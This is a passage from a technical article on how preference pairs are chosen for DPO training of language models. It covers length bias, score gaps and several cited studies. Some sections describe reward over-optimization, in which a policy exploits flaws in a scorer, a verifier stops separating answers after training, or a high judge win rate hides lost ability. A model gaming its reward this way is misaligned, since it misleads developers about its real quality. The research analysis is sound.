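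The score gap varies from prompt to prompt, so the last step is to average over it. If the gap is roughly normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and $a$ is the factor 0.31 or 0.53, the average is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{a\,m}{\sqrt{1 + a^2 s^2}}\right)$$

For $N = 5$, the standard deviation of the gap is 0.864, according to Minitab's *Unbiasing constants d2(), d3(), and d4()*. The formula then gives $\Phi(0.69)$, or 76%, for length and $\Phi(1.12)$, or 87%, for quality. For $N = 2$, the exact answer is $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, where $\rho$ is the correlation with the score.

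| | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score gap | 1.13 | 2.33 | 5.5 |
| Average quality gap | 0.68 | 1.40 | 3.3 |
| Average length gap | 0.45 | 0.93 | 2.2 |
| Pairs in which the chosen response is better | 70% | 87% | 99.7% |
| Pairs in which the chosen response is longer | 63% | 76% | 95% |

The average length gap grows almost fivefold from $N = 2$ to $N = 200$, while its standard deviation stays at about 1.3. Among the selected responses, the correlation between score and length rises from 0.40 at $N = 2$ to 0.51 at $N = 5$ and 0.77 at $N = 200$, although the slope is 0.4 throughout.

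A weaker bias follows the same pattern. If length correlates 0.2 with the score, the longer response is chosen in 56% of pairs at $N = 2$, 63% at $N = 5$ and 79% at $N = 200$.

Choosing more extreme pairs leaves the ratio of the average quality gap to the average length gap unchanged, so it does not favour length over quality. The ratio of the weights that a policy would learn under Moya and colleagues' equation from the previous section also stays the same. If quality and length are uncorrelated across the policy's responses, the weight on quality is 1.5 times the weight on length at every $N$. A correlation changes this ratio, but the ratio still doesn't depend on $N$.

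Length does become a more reliable cue on its own as $N$ grows. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, the rejected response is the longer one in about 3,700 pairs at $N = 2$, 2,400 at $N = 5$ and 500 at $N = 200$. As with the headings in the previous section, more extreme pairs leave fewer exceptions to correct a policy that relies on the cue.

A developer who switches from random pairs to pairing the best and worst of five responses cuts the number of wrong labels by more than half but loses about a third of the pairs that contradict the length cue.

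### Why the extremes look more reliable than they are

Researchers sometimes defend comparing only extreme groups by arguing that people in the middle are hard to measure, so dropping them leaves cleaner data. Preacher and colleagues tested this with a model of a 15-item questionnaire. They measured reliability, the share of variance in observed scores that comes from real differences between people rather than measurement error.

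Reliability was 0.81 for the whole population and 0.88 for the top and bottom quarters combined. The combined figure is higher because the two groups are far apart, with average scores of 3 and 12, and the distance between them counts as real variance. The questionnaire did not measure anyone in the two groups more accurately. Within either quarter alone, reliability was only 0.35, compared with 0.42 in the middle half.

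A developer who tests a judge on best-versus-worst pairs can make the same mistake. In the worked example, the judge picks the better response in 70% of random pairs and in 87% of best-versus-worst pairs from five samples. A developer who checked the judge against human experts only on best-versus-worst pairs would overrate it and expect too much of it when comparing two fairly good answers.

If a judge resembles the questionnaire, it separates good responses from bad ones well but has low reliability within each tail, so it orders the good ones poorly. The response the rule selects as best may then be no better than the second or third, and may have scored highest because of its length or by chance.

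### The top-scored response is partly lucky

A response can get the highest of five scores because it is very good, because the judge's random error was positive, or for both reasons. When the judge scores it again, the error will probably be smaller, so the score will tend to fall. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it is strongest for the most extreme scores.

Preacher and colleagues simulated 1,000 people who took the same test twice, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two results. Of the 500 people in the top and bottom quarters on the first test, only 345 were in the same quarter on the second. Of the other 155, 154 had moved to the middle half and one had moved to the opposite quarter. For preference pairs, this suggests that the label usually identifies the better response correctly, since random error rarely moves a response from one extreme to the other. The gap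 between the two scores is less reliable, because selecting the highest and lowest scores also selects for errors that widen it.

In the worked example, the top-scored of five responses has an average score 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, but its average quality is only $0.6 \times 1.16 = 0.70$ standard deviations above. A perfect judge would have picked a response whose quality averaged 1.16 above.

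Random error in the judge's scores causes only part of the shortfall. Suppose the judge scores the same responses twice, and the two sets of scores correlate 0.8. If random error were the judge's only flaw, its scores would correlate $\sqrt{0.8} = 0.89$ with quality, and the top-scored response would have an average quality of 1.04. The rest of the drop, from 1.04 to 0.70, comes from the judge's consistent preferences for something other than quality.

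Averaging many scores for each response would remove the luck but keep these preferences. In the example, it would raise the score's correlation with quality from 0.6 to 0.67 and its correlation with length from 0.4 to 0.45. The chosen response would then be better in 90% of best-versus-worst pairs from five samples, up from 87%, but it would also be longer in 78%, up from 76%, which makes length a slightly better cue to which response was chosen.

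The shortfall grows with more samples. The top-scored of 200 responses has an average score of about 2.75 and an average quality of about 1.65, a shortfall of 1.1 instead of 0.46. These figures assume that the judge's errors follow a normal distribution. If a reward model occasionally gives a very high score to a bad response, a large sample is more likely to contain such a response, and the rule will select it.

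### What the missing middle would have shown

Comparing two extreme groups can show that $y$ is higher at one end than at the other, but not the shape of the relationship in between. A researcher with only the two ends will usually fit a straight line. Preacher and colleagues recommend against comparing only extreme groups whenever a curved relationship is a serious possibility.

Length and quality may well have a curved relationship. Suppose a prompt needs about 250 words to answer properly, so that responses of 100 words leave out something important, while those between 250 and 400 words are equally good. The worst response will usually be one of the short ones and the best will be one of the longer ones, so the longer response wins nearly every pair. If a 250-word response were compared with a 400-word one, the shorter would win about half the time, which would indicate that extra length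 had stopped helping. Best-versus-worst pairs leave out that comparison, so a policy trained on them could learn to keep adding length after it stops helping.

Many researchers who compare only the extremes also replace the scores in the two groups with the labels "high" and "low". Preacher and colleagues consider this the most important habit to change. It has less statistical power than keeping the original scores, and it treats everyone in a group as alike even though the cutoffs are partly arbitrary. If only a quarter of a population truly belongs in the low group, for example, assigning the lowest third to it misclassifies some people.

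DPO's "chosen" and "rejected" are labels of this kind. Under the LLM-jp-4 filter for helpfulness pairs, a response that scored 8 can be rejected for one prompt, against a 10, and chosen for another, against a 6. This does less harm than it would in a psychological study, because DPO compares responses only within a prompt, where the 8 did score lower than the 10. But training still lowers the relative probability of a good answer when it is paired with a better one.

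Researchers can keep some of the benefit without losing the middle by oversampling, which means collecting extra cases from one part of the range while still including the rest. Hauner and colleagues tested this with simulated data on a rare outcome affecting 5% of people. They made people in the top quarter of a risk factor four or eight times as likely to enter the sample as people in the other quarters. This lowered the estimated effects, but by too little to matter in typical behavioural research.

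Hauner and colleagues' result supports keeping intermediate cases, but it is weaker evidence about inflated correlations. They estimated raw regression coefficients, which should change little when cases are selected on the predictor. They also oversampled only one end, while best-versus-worst pairs use both ends.

The worked example gives a more direct estimate for preference pairs. If a developer samples five responses per prompt and uses all ten possible pairs, the chosen response is longer in 63% of them, the same as for $N = 2$, because each pair taken alone is a random pair. In a dataset that is half best-versus-worst pairs and half random pairs, the chosen response is longer in 69% of pairs. The share of correct labels also falls, from 87% with only best-versus-worst pairs to 79% for the mixed dataset and 70% for all pairs.

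### Where the analogy with psychology fails

A psychologist who estimates a relationship from extreme groups can correct the estimate afterwards. The slope is already unbiased, and a formula Karl Pearson published in 1903 converts the inflated correlation to an estimate for the full population. DPO, by contrast, uses the pairs to change the model itself. Training has no later step that corrects for the selection, and the policy receives no information that the pairs came from the extremes.

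Selecting on the score leaves the slope that predicts length from the score unbiased, but this is little reassurance to someone training a model, because DPO predicts in the opposite direction. It fits the policy to predict which response scored higher from the text of the two responses, including their length. Selecting on the score strengthens this prediction, as the rise from 63% to 95% in the table shows.

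However, a developer needs an accurate effect size less than a psychologist does. Preference training mainly has to learn which direction is better, and comparing extreme groups is a good way to find that. But a psychologist chooses one $y$ to study, while a policy can respond to any difference between the two responses.

The costs are also different. Each person in a brain imaging study needs an expensive scan, so halving the number of participants is worth some loss of information. Another response from a language model costs little, so a developer can keep responses from the middle, but can also select much more extreme pairs than psychologists normally do. A developer can generate 200 responses to every prompt and keep only two, whereas no psychologist would normally screen 200 people to study two of them. Splits into thirds or quarters resemble best-versus-worst pairs from three or four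 samples, and at that level the inflation of a correlation is modest.

Finally, measuring people at the extremes leaves the rest of the population unchanged, whereas preference training is meant to make the model's future responses more like the chosen ones. If the developer then samples new responses to build another set of pairs, both the best and the worst come from a model that the first set has already changed. A bias towards length can therefore build up over successive rounds, even if the judge's correlation with length never rises.

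## Choosing how far apart the two responses should be

A developer who samples hundreds of responses to each prompt can pair any two of them. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao and colleagues compared 21 ways to choose the pair. They used the base and instruct versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and gave the base versions supervised fine-tuning first. Each model generated 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and the reward model ArmoRM scored them.

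The researchers kept seven responses from each set of 200: the highest-scored, the lowest-scored, and the five with scores closest to the mean $\mu$ and to one and two standard deviations $\sigma$ above and below it. Seven responses make 21 pairs, so the researchers trained each model 21 times from the same starting point, once per type of pair, and tested the 84 resulting models on AlpacaEval 2.

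### The lowest-scored response makes a poor rejected response

In most cases, the best pair was $\mu+2\sigma$ against $\mu-2\sigma$. Training on this pair raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate from 23.8% to 48.2%. The usual method of pairing the best and worst of five responses gave 45.2%, and pairing two good responses, $\mu+2\sigma$ and $\mu+\sigma$, gave only 34.6%.

The researchers repeated part of the comparison for this model with 400 samples per prompt. The table shows length-controlled win rates in percent.

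| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: $\mu+2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| $\mu-2\sigma$ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| $\mu-\sigma$ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| $\mu$ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | 28.4 | – |

All of these scores are above the untrained model's 23.8%, so even the worst pairing rule improved the model. (The paper's 400-sample table lists the untrained model at 16.6%, but that is the score of a different model after training and looks like a copying error.) A win rate near 45% on 805 instructions has a standard error of about 1.75 points, so differences of a point or two mean little. The drop of seven points or more between $\mu-2\sigma$ and the lowest score is harder to attribute to chance.

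Xiao and colleagues conclude that $\mu-2\sigma$ is the crucial position for the rejected response, but their table supports a looser rule. When the highest-scored response is chosen, any rejected response from the mean down to $\mu-2\sigma$ gives nearly the same result, and only the lowest-scored one does badly. When $\mu+2\sigma$ is chosen, moving the rejected response from the mean down to $\mu-2\sigma$ adds about four points, so a lower rejected response may still help somewhat.

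Their practical recipe also fits the looser rule. It uses the highest-scored of all $n$ responses as chosen and the lowest-scored of a random five as rejected, which the researchers describe as a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average only $1.16\sigma$ below the mean. Win rates still rose as $n$ went from 5 to 200 for all four models, except for a slight drop between 100 and 200 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

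Going from best-versus-worst of five to the highest of 400 against $\mu-2\sigma$ raised the win rate by only about four points and took 80 times as many samples. The *SimPO* paper reported a win rate of 48.2% for DPO on the same model with five samples, so two teams using nearly the same recipe got results three points apart.

### Why the minimum fails

Best-versus-worst pairs of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses gave the win rates below. The third column shows where the lowest score falls on average if scores are normally distributed. The last column, which is for an explanation discussed below, assumes that one response in 200 is broken in some way and scores lower than all the others.

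| Samples per prompt | Win rate | Average position of the lowest score | Pairs with a broken rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.2% | $\mu-1.16\sigma$ | 2% |
| 20 | 46.9% | $\mu-1.87\sigma$ | 10% |
| 60 | 43.0% | $\mu-2.32\sigma$ | 26% |
| 400 | 42.0% | $\mu-2.97\sigma$ | 87% |

Xiao and colleagues attribute the disappointing win rates to overfitting, because the pairs that produced them also gave the lowest training loss. But they trained for only one epoch, so the loss at each step came from pairs the model hadn't seen before. An overfitted model would do badly on new pairs, and this one did well. So it had learned something that reliably separates the highest-scored response from the lowest, but what it learned didn't help it write better answers.

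Their appendix adds a mathematical argument that extreme pairs teach little. The highest and lowest of $n$ normal scores are roughly $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ apart, and the researchers put this gap into the DPO loss, where a large difference leaves almost no training signal. But the argument uses $r$ for two different quantities. In the DPO loss, $r$ is the implicit reward, which depends on the policy's own probabilities, while the gap is between the reward model's scores. Those scores do not appear in the DPO loss, so multiplying them all by ten would change the calculation without affecting training.

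A weaker version of the argument could still be right. Responses with very different scores may be easier to tell apart, so their implicit rewards separate sooner and the signal fades earlier, as in the example with the friendly opening. The loss curves fit this. However, pairing the highest-scoring response with one at $\mu-2\sigma$ gave 49.1%, while pairing one at $\mu+2\sigma$ with the lowest-scoring response gave 39.4%. With 400 samples, both gaps are roughly $5\sigma$, so the size of the gap cannot explain the difference of about ten points.

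Reward model errors are another possible explanation. The worked example in the previous section showed that more extreme pairs have fewer wrong labels if these errors are normally distributed, so this explanation requires unusually large errors at the bottom of the range. For instance, a reward model might give a very low score to a good but terse answer. Even then, the label would be wrong only if that answer were better than the highest-scored of 400 responses. Errors at the top don't seem to matter much here, because replacing the highest-scored response with the one at $\mu+2\sigma$ changed the win rate by less than two points when the rejected response was at $\mu-2\sigma$.

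The lowest-scored responses may also be broken text, since sampling at a temperature of 0.8 occasionally produces responses that repeat themselves, switch language or break off. A pair with such a response teaches the model to avoid something it rarely does, and teaches it little about what separates a good answer from an ordinary one. Broken text is also easy to recognise, which would explain the low training loss. The response at $\mu-2\sigma$ is about the ninth-lowest of 400, so it would usually be an ordinary bad answer.

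This explanation fits best, but the evidence is indirect. In the table, the assumed share of rejected responses that are broken rises from 26% to 87% between 60 and 400 samples, while the win rate falls by only one point. At 400 samples, improvement in the chosen response may offset some of the harm, or the assumed rate of one broken response in 200 may be wrong. Reading the lowest-scored responses would be a more direct test, as would removing the broken ones and training again.

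Xiao and colleagues also tried rejecting the responses closest to $\mu-3\sigma$ and $\mu-4\sigma$ in the 200-sample setting. The win rates were 44.1% and 43.6%, compared with 43.1% when rejecting the lowest-scoring response. If scores are normally distributed, the response closest to $\mu-4\sigma$ is almost always the lowest-scoring one, and the response closest to $\mu-3\sigma$ is the lowest-scoring one for about three-quarters of prompts or more. The three datasets were therefore probably almost the same, so these results are better evidence of the noise between training runs than of the effect of rejecting responses further below the mean.

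### When a higher score stops meaning a better response

Choosing the highest-scoring response also risks reward over-optimization, where the score keeps rising after true quality has stopped improving. Suppose one response in a thousand is bad but exploits a flaw in the scorer and gets the top score. Such a response will be the chosen one for 0.5% of prompts with five samples per prompt, 18% with 200, and 33% with 400.

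Xiao and colleagues show that the average score of the three highest-scored responses grows with the number of samples. That would happen with any scorer, even a random one, so it isn't evidence of better quality. Win rates are more informative, and when the rejected response was the lowest-scored of five, they kept rising or levelled off as the number of samples grew to 200. This suggests that over-optimization from choosing high-scored responses was mild for ArmoRM on these prompts. The same was true with a second reward model, Skywork. With a weaker scorer, over-optimization could become a problem at far fewer samples.

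Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, show how a scorer can lose its value for picking the best response after the policy improves. One task uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and an answer succeeds only if it meets a format requirement as well as the rest of the target. Before DPO, the success rate was 30% for single answers and 73% for answers chosen from 16 using the system's own scores. After DPO, the rates were 65% and 67%.

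At least one of the 16 answers succeeded for 87% of problems before training and 93% after. But choosing by score achieved 76% of the possible improvement over a random pick before training and 9% after.

The cause lies partly in what the scores measured. One part of the scorer checks the format, and the share of answers with the right format rose from 42% to 98%. To see what this does, let $q$ be the share of failed answers that have the right format but fail for another reason. The probability that the format score ranks a random success above a random failure, known as the AUC, is

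$$\text{AUC} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

$A_{\text{own}}$ is the AUC when the failure has the wrong format, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is the AUC when it has the right one. A perfect format checker has $A_{\text{own}} = 1$ and $A_{\text{cross}} = 0.5$, because it cannot distinguish between two well-formatted answers. Its overall AUC is therefore $1 - q/2$, where $q$ is the share of failures with the right format. Training raised $q$ from 0.16 to 0.96, so even a perfect checker's AUC would have dropped from 0.92 to 0.52. The measured values were 0.92 and 0.51.

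When a developer builds a second round of best-versus-worst pairs with the same scorer, the highest-ranked response may be hardly better than a random one. In the first round, the scorer can separate good responses from bad ones by something the policy often gets wrong. If the policy then learns to get it right, the scorer has little left to separate responses by.

Cieślak and Łubiński compared two ways of scoring on a second task, where an output must be feasible and meet a condition on mass. A single classifier for overall success achieved 49–60% of the improvement possible from picking the best sample. A scorer that evaluated the two conditions separately, using one as a gate, achieved 90–94%.

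Training against a weak judge can do more obvious damage. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) used online DPO, which samples new responses from the current policy and labels new pairs throughout training. When the judge was DeBERTa, a small model, the trained policies often won more than 90% of that judge's comparisons with the untrained model, but some lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy on standard benchmarks. Stronger judges gave smaller gains in win rate and did less harm. A high win rate from the judge used in training can therefore hide a serious loss of ability. The result doesn't show how many samples a best-versus-worst rule can safely use, because these policies learned from the judge over many updates.

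### A better chosen response or a wider gap

Using a higher-scoring chosen response both improves the quality of that response and widens the score gap between it and the rejected one. Pan and colleagues, who derived the density-ratio formula for the ideal DPO policy, also ran experiments that partly separate these two effects.

They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. They took 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2 and 41,633 from UltraFeedback, both public datasets. For each prompt, they collected five responses from sources including people and other models, and ranked them with a Skywork reward model. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs.

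| Chosen / rejected | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Best / worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best / low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best / medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best / high | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| High / worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Medium / worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Low / worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

Best-versus-worst pairs performed best on both datasets, but the choice of rejected response made little difference. On UltraFeedback, rejecting the worst response instead of the second-best more than tripled the average score gap, from 2.3 to 7.6, but added only 2.9 points to the win rate. Choosing the best response instead of a low-scoring one roughly doubled the gap, from 3.6 to 7.6, and added 10.7 points. Most of that gain must come from the better chosen response, since changing the rejected response widened the gap more but raised the win rate much less.

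A second experiment controls the gap more closely. With the average gap at about 3.5, raising the average score of the chosen responses from −5.15 to −2.98 increased the win rate from 24.3% to 33.0%. Then Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses the same and changed the rejected ones. Widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 raised the win rate by 1.4 points, and in another set of pairs, widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 raised it by 0.8.

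The paper also reports larger gains from a wide gap, of 3.0 and 4.6 points, but part of the gain comes from better chosen responses. Although the paper puts these comparisons under the heading that chosen quality stays constant, the chosen responses in the wide-gap datasets scored 0.6 and 1.4 higher on average. The tests with identical chosen responses are more reliable evidence of the gap's effect.

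The source of the responses affects how to interpret these results. Other models wrote many of the chosen responses, so they could contain things the policy would not have produced itself. Ordinary fine-tuning on the best UltraFeedback responses alone reached 35.8%, close to the 36.5% from best-versus-worst pairs. In the standard recipe, the policy writes both responses, so the chosen one is only as good as the best of its own five attempts. The policy then has less to learn from copying the chosen response, and more depends on the comparison with the rejected one.

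Pan and colleagues also found some support for using the policy's own responses. They replaced a tenth of the best-versus-low pairs with pairs that included the best of eight responses sampled from the policy. The sampled response became the chosen one if it outscored the original chosen response, and the rejected one otherwise. This raised the UltraFeedback win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, a larger gain than any change of rejected response in the table produced. Replacing a fifth of the pairs gave about the same result.

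### Pairs from a larger and a smaller model

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, started from the same model but reached a different conclusion. They used fixed pairs of a larger and a smaller model, the method Curci and colleagues later tested. The seven Qwen 2.5 Instruct models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, make 21 such pairs. They measured the average quality gap by having GPT-4o grade 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5.

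The trained models' average score on 11 benchmarks rose as the quality gap increased to about 0.55, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen responses mattered less. Chosen responses from a model much weaker than the policy gave smaller gains, but once the chosen responses were about as good as the policy's own, improving them further added little.

Training on pairs that prefer a 3B model's response over a 1.5B model's raised the policy's average score from 57.2 to 63.4. The 3B model itself averages 57.5. Training on Tülu 3's original preference data, which has responses from much stronger models and labels from GPT-4o, gave an average of 63.0.

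These results show that a policy can do much better than the responses it learns to prefer, which is hard to reconcile with Pan and colleagues' conclusion from their own experiments that the chosen responses set a ceiling. On AlpacaEval 2, the 3B model has a length-controlled win rate of 17.8%. The policy that learned to prefer its responses over those of the 1.5B model reached 36.1%, about twice as high. That is almost the same as the 36.5% that Pan and colleagues got from the best responses in UltraFeedback, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because Geng and colleagues had far more prompts, about 265,000, and a different evaluation setup.

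Geng and colleagues' results are also relevant to the main argument for extreme pairs, which is that fewer of them are mislabeled. The 3B-over-1.5B pairs always label the larger model's answer as better, but GPT-4o agreed with only 80.5% of these labels. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave a benchmark average of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the original labels. If GPT-4o is right about the disagreements, correcting almost a fifth of the labels brought no benefit.

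Two of the 21 combinations made the policy worse than it was before training. One paired the 72B model's responses with the 32B model's, and the other paired them with the 14B model's. During training on these pairs, the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell. Geng and colleagues suggest that this drop does the most harm when both responses are much better than what the policy would write, because training then suppresses the good behaviour in both.

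A small gap alone would not explain the damage. If the two models' answers were equally good, the labels would be close to random, and random labels should leave a policy roughly unchanged. The fall in probability described earlier under likelihood displacement could account for the rest of the damage, but Geng and colleagues didn't test their explanation by, for example, adding a term that keeps the chosen response's probability from falling.

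### What the three studies agree on

All three studies find that widening the gap between the two responses helps at first and then stops helping. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, lowering the rejected response from $\mu+2\sigma$ to the mean raised the win rate from 28.4% to 48.2%, and lowering it further to $\mu-2\sigma$ added only one more point. Pan and colleagues' experiments mostly cover the range where widening the gap no longer helps, while Geng and colleagues' show both the initial gain and the leveling off. The three scoring scales can't be converted into one another, so a gap of 0.55 points in GPT-4o's scores can't be used as a threshold for ArmoRM or Skywork scores.

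Only Xiao and colleagues found a decline at the widest gaps, and only they rejected the lowest-scoring of dozens or hundreds of responses. Pan and colleagues rejected the worst of five. Geng and colleagues rejected typical answers from a smaller model, even where the quality gap was largest. A wide average gap between two models is therefore quite different from a pair that includes a one-in-400 outlier.

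The two studies disagree about the chosen response partly because they measure performance differently. Pan and colleagues' largest effect, 10.7 points, is on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares chat answers. The same change in UltraFeedback pairs added between 0.9 and 6.1 points on the other four benchmarks. Geng and colleagues average 11 benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2, so a 10.7-point gain there would raise their average by about one point. Their flat line and Pan and colleagues' steep one could therefore partly reflect the same behaviour.

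Geng and colleagues' recipe also worked on OLMo 2 7B, raising its average score from 50.0 to 55.0, while Curci and colleagues got no average gain from fixed pairs of models on OLMo 2 1B. The two studies used different policy sizes, pairs of models and benchmarks, and neither shows which of these differences mattered. The importance of the chosen response also doesn't explain why 72B responses, the best in Geng and colleagues' data, did harm when the rejected responses were also good.

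These disagreements matter little for a developer with four or five samples per prompt. The best and worst of five are far enough apart to avoid the weak results from small gaps, and the worst is rarely an outlier. With dozens of samples or more, the evidence favours pairing the highest-scored response with a rejected one that scores above the minimum.

### Choosing pairs by what they would teach

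Three papers from 2026 select pairs by criteria other than the distance between scores. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, consider a developer who can generate many responses cheaply but has to pay people to label each pair. The developer must select the pairs before anyone knows which response in each is better.

Their criterion uses two matrices. For each pair, let $g$ be the gradient of the difference in implicit reward, which shows how that difference responds to each of the model's weights. $\Sigma$ is the average of $gg^{\top}$ over the selected pairs, and shows in which directions they can teach the model something. $I$ shows in which directions a change in the weights has a large effect on the policy's responses. For a simplified class of policies and a large enough number of labels $n$, Han and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the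 best possible policy is, up to a constant factor, at most

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\operatorname{tr}\!\big(I\,\Sigma^{\dagger}\big)$$

where $\Sigma^{\dagger}$ is a form of inverse that also works for singular matrices. They prove a lower bound of the same form, so no training method can do fundamentally better with the same pairs.

With a single feature, the criterion selects the pairs that differ most in that feature, as in the extreme groups approach. With two features, variety in how the pairs differ can matter more than the size of the differences. Suppose that every pair differs by 2 points in quality and 1 point in length, and that $I$ is the identity matrix. If the better response is longer in half of the pairs and shorter in the other half, the trace is 1.25. If it is longer in 90% of pairs, the trace rises to 3.5. At 99%, the trace is about 32, so a developer would need roughly 25 times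 as many labels to learn the two effects as well as in the balanced case.

The exceptions that extreme pairing removes therefore help the model learn and limit its reliance on a shortcut. The calculation assumes Bradley-Terry label noise, so its exact figures don't apply to pairs that a reward model has already ranked.

Han and colleagues tested the criterion in simulations with 16 candidate responses for each of 200 prompts. The shortfall was 4–44% smaller than with Dope, an earlier method for selecting comparisons, and 58–61% smaller than with a one-batch version of ActiveDPO, another earlier method. They also trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on half or 60% of the roughly 160,000 pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. GPT-4.1 judged the results, and models trained on pairs selected by the criterion had higher win rates than models trained on the same number of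 arbitrary pairs at all three sampling temperatures. Neither test included best-versus-worst pairs, which would require the developer to have scores in advance.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, ask which pair would improve the policy most in a single DPO step. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the scores of the two responses. If the gradients of their log-probabilities have the same length and are at right angles, the expected improvement in score is proportional to

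$$\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l)-\hat r(y_w)\big)\,(s_w-s_l)$$

At the start of training, the first factor is the same for all pairs, so the formula favours the pair with the largest score gap, which is the best response against the worst. Later it favours pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly.

The assumption that the gradients are at right angles is doubtful for two responses from the same model, because they often share wording. If the gradients have equal length and a cosine of $c$ between them, Jin and colleagues' more general equation has an extra factor of $1-c$. A pair with a gap of 4 and a cosine of 0.8 would then improve the policy less than a pair with a gap of 2 and a cosine of 0.3. So even for a single step, the pair with the largest score gap is the best choice only if the gradients overlap about equally in all pairs.

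They tested both versions of the rule on four writing tasks in which Llama 2 7B imitates a particular user. The model wrote ten candidates per prompt, and the score was ROUGE, which measures how much wording a text shares with what the user actually wrote. On news headlines, best-versus-worst pairs gave a ROUGE-1 score of 0.251, compared with 0.224 after supervised fine-tuning alone. Picking the candidates with the highest and lowest implicit reward from the model itself, as the earlier method DICE does, gave 0.196. Adding the factor for wrongly ranked pairs raised the best-versus-worst score from 0.251 to 0.264 on headlines, but added less than 0.003 on the other three tasks.

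ROUGE was also the test measure, so the results show that extreme pairs work well when the score is exactly what the developer wants to improve. They can't show the harm caused by a biased scorer.

Oh and colleagues compared random pairs with a method that first selects the prompts on which the policy is most uncertain, then takes the pairs from those prompts that differ most in implicit reward. A judge labeled the same number of pairs for each method. In tests of harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions on models with up to 7 billion parameters, the selection method did not consistently achieve a higher win rate than random pairs. It also made each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy take about 20 times as long.

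Selecting pairs by their difference in implicit reward did protect one fragile model, Gemma-2B. With a safety-specific judge, its benchmark accuracy changed by an average of −9.6 points after training on random pairs, with a standard deviation of 15.9 between runs, because some runs collapsed. With selected pairs, the average change was 0.1 points and the standard deviation 0.4. Two stronger models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, showed much smaller differences. A large difference in implicit reward means that the policy's probabilities have already moved apart on two responses, regardless of how a judge scores them, so this comparison doesn't show whether random pairs would also match pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

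## When the chosen responses are longer

Language models usually write longer answers after DPO. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) trained six models on UltraFeedback pairs, and their AlpacaEval 2 answers became 8% to 41% longer. The growth could come from a scorer that favours long answers, a length gap in the pairs, or the DPO loss, which sums the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens.

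### Reward models err in both directions

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on GSM8K maths problems. For each problem, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote a correct answer, an incorrect answer and a wordier version of the correct one. These averaged 171, 184 and 477 words respectively. The researchers counted how often each reward model scored each correct version above the incorrect answer. If length had no effect, the rate would be the same for the concise and wordy versions.

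They also tested a correction that needs no retraining. A reward model computes its score from a list of internal numbers, its final-layer activation $h$. Subtracting the average activation for concise answers from the average for wordy ones, and scaling the result to length 1, gives a direction $p$ that tracks wordiness. The correction removes that direction before the model computes its score:

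$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the correction.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Wordy correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

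DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones of similar length, so its 83.7% score when the correct answer was wordy came from a preference for length. The four newer models have the opposite bias, and their scores fell by 7.5 to 25 points when the correct answer was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that the curation overcorrected. Some of the drop may be justified, though, because a small model padded the answers and could have added mistakes.

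A best-versus-worst rule compares responses to the same prompt, so the correlation between score and length within a prompt matters most. Fein and colleagues measured this correlation over 64 responses to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts and found that it ranged from −0.06 for the AllenAI model to 0.17 for DeBERTa. All three Skywork models had positive correlations on these prompts, although they had penalised wordy maths answers, so the direction of the length bias depends on the prompts as well as the reward model.

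Correlations pooled across prompts can be misleading. An earlier correction by Huang and colleagues reduced the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.32 to 0.04, but within prompts the average size rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and three of the five correlations changed from positive to negative. Removing the direction $p$ reduced the within-prompt average to 0.04. When each reward model picked the best of 64 responses, removing $p$ improved the length-controlled win rate for four of the five models. For the AllenAI model, the responses picked with $p$ removed won only 46% of comparisons with those picked without the correction.

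A scorer's bias can carry over to the policy. When Geng and colleagues used GPT-4o's labels instead of always favouring the larger model's answer, the trained policy wrote answers about 200 characters longer on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, although only a fifth of the labels differed.

### A small gap in the data, a doubling in the answers

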